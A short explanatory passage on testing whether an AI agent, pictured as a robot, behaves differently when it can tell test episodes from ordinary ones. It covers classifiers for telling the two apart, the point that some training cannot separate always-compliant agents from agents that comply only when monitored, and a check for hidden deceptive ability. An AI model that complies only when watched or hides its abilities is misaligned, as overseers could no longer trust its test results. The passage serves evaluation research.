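For a silent robot, researchers can train a small classifier to tell test episodes from ordinary ones using only what the robot observes. If the classifier succeeds, the robot could in principle do the same. Test episodes should be harder to distinguish if they are copies of ordinary episodes with only the shutter changed. If the classifier fails, that is weaker evidence that the robot can't tell them apart, because the robot may pick up on something the classifier missed.

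Mitrani Hadida and colleagues point out that if training never includes unobserved episodes, an agent that always complies earns the same reward as one that complies only when monitored. Such training therefore offers no protection against the second kind of agent. Leike and colleagues accept that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one.

A robot may also pass because it isn't able to mislead anyone. To check, researchers can reward a copy of it for sending guards to the wrong exit. If the copy soon learns to do this, the original probably had most of the ability and didn't use it. If the copy never learns, the pass is evidence that the robot can't yet mislead anyone, and the researchers will need to repeat the test after any further training.
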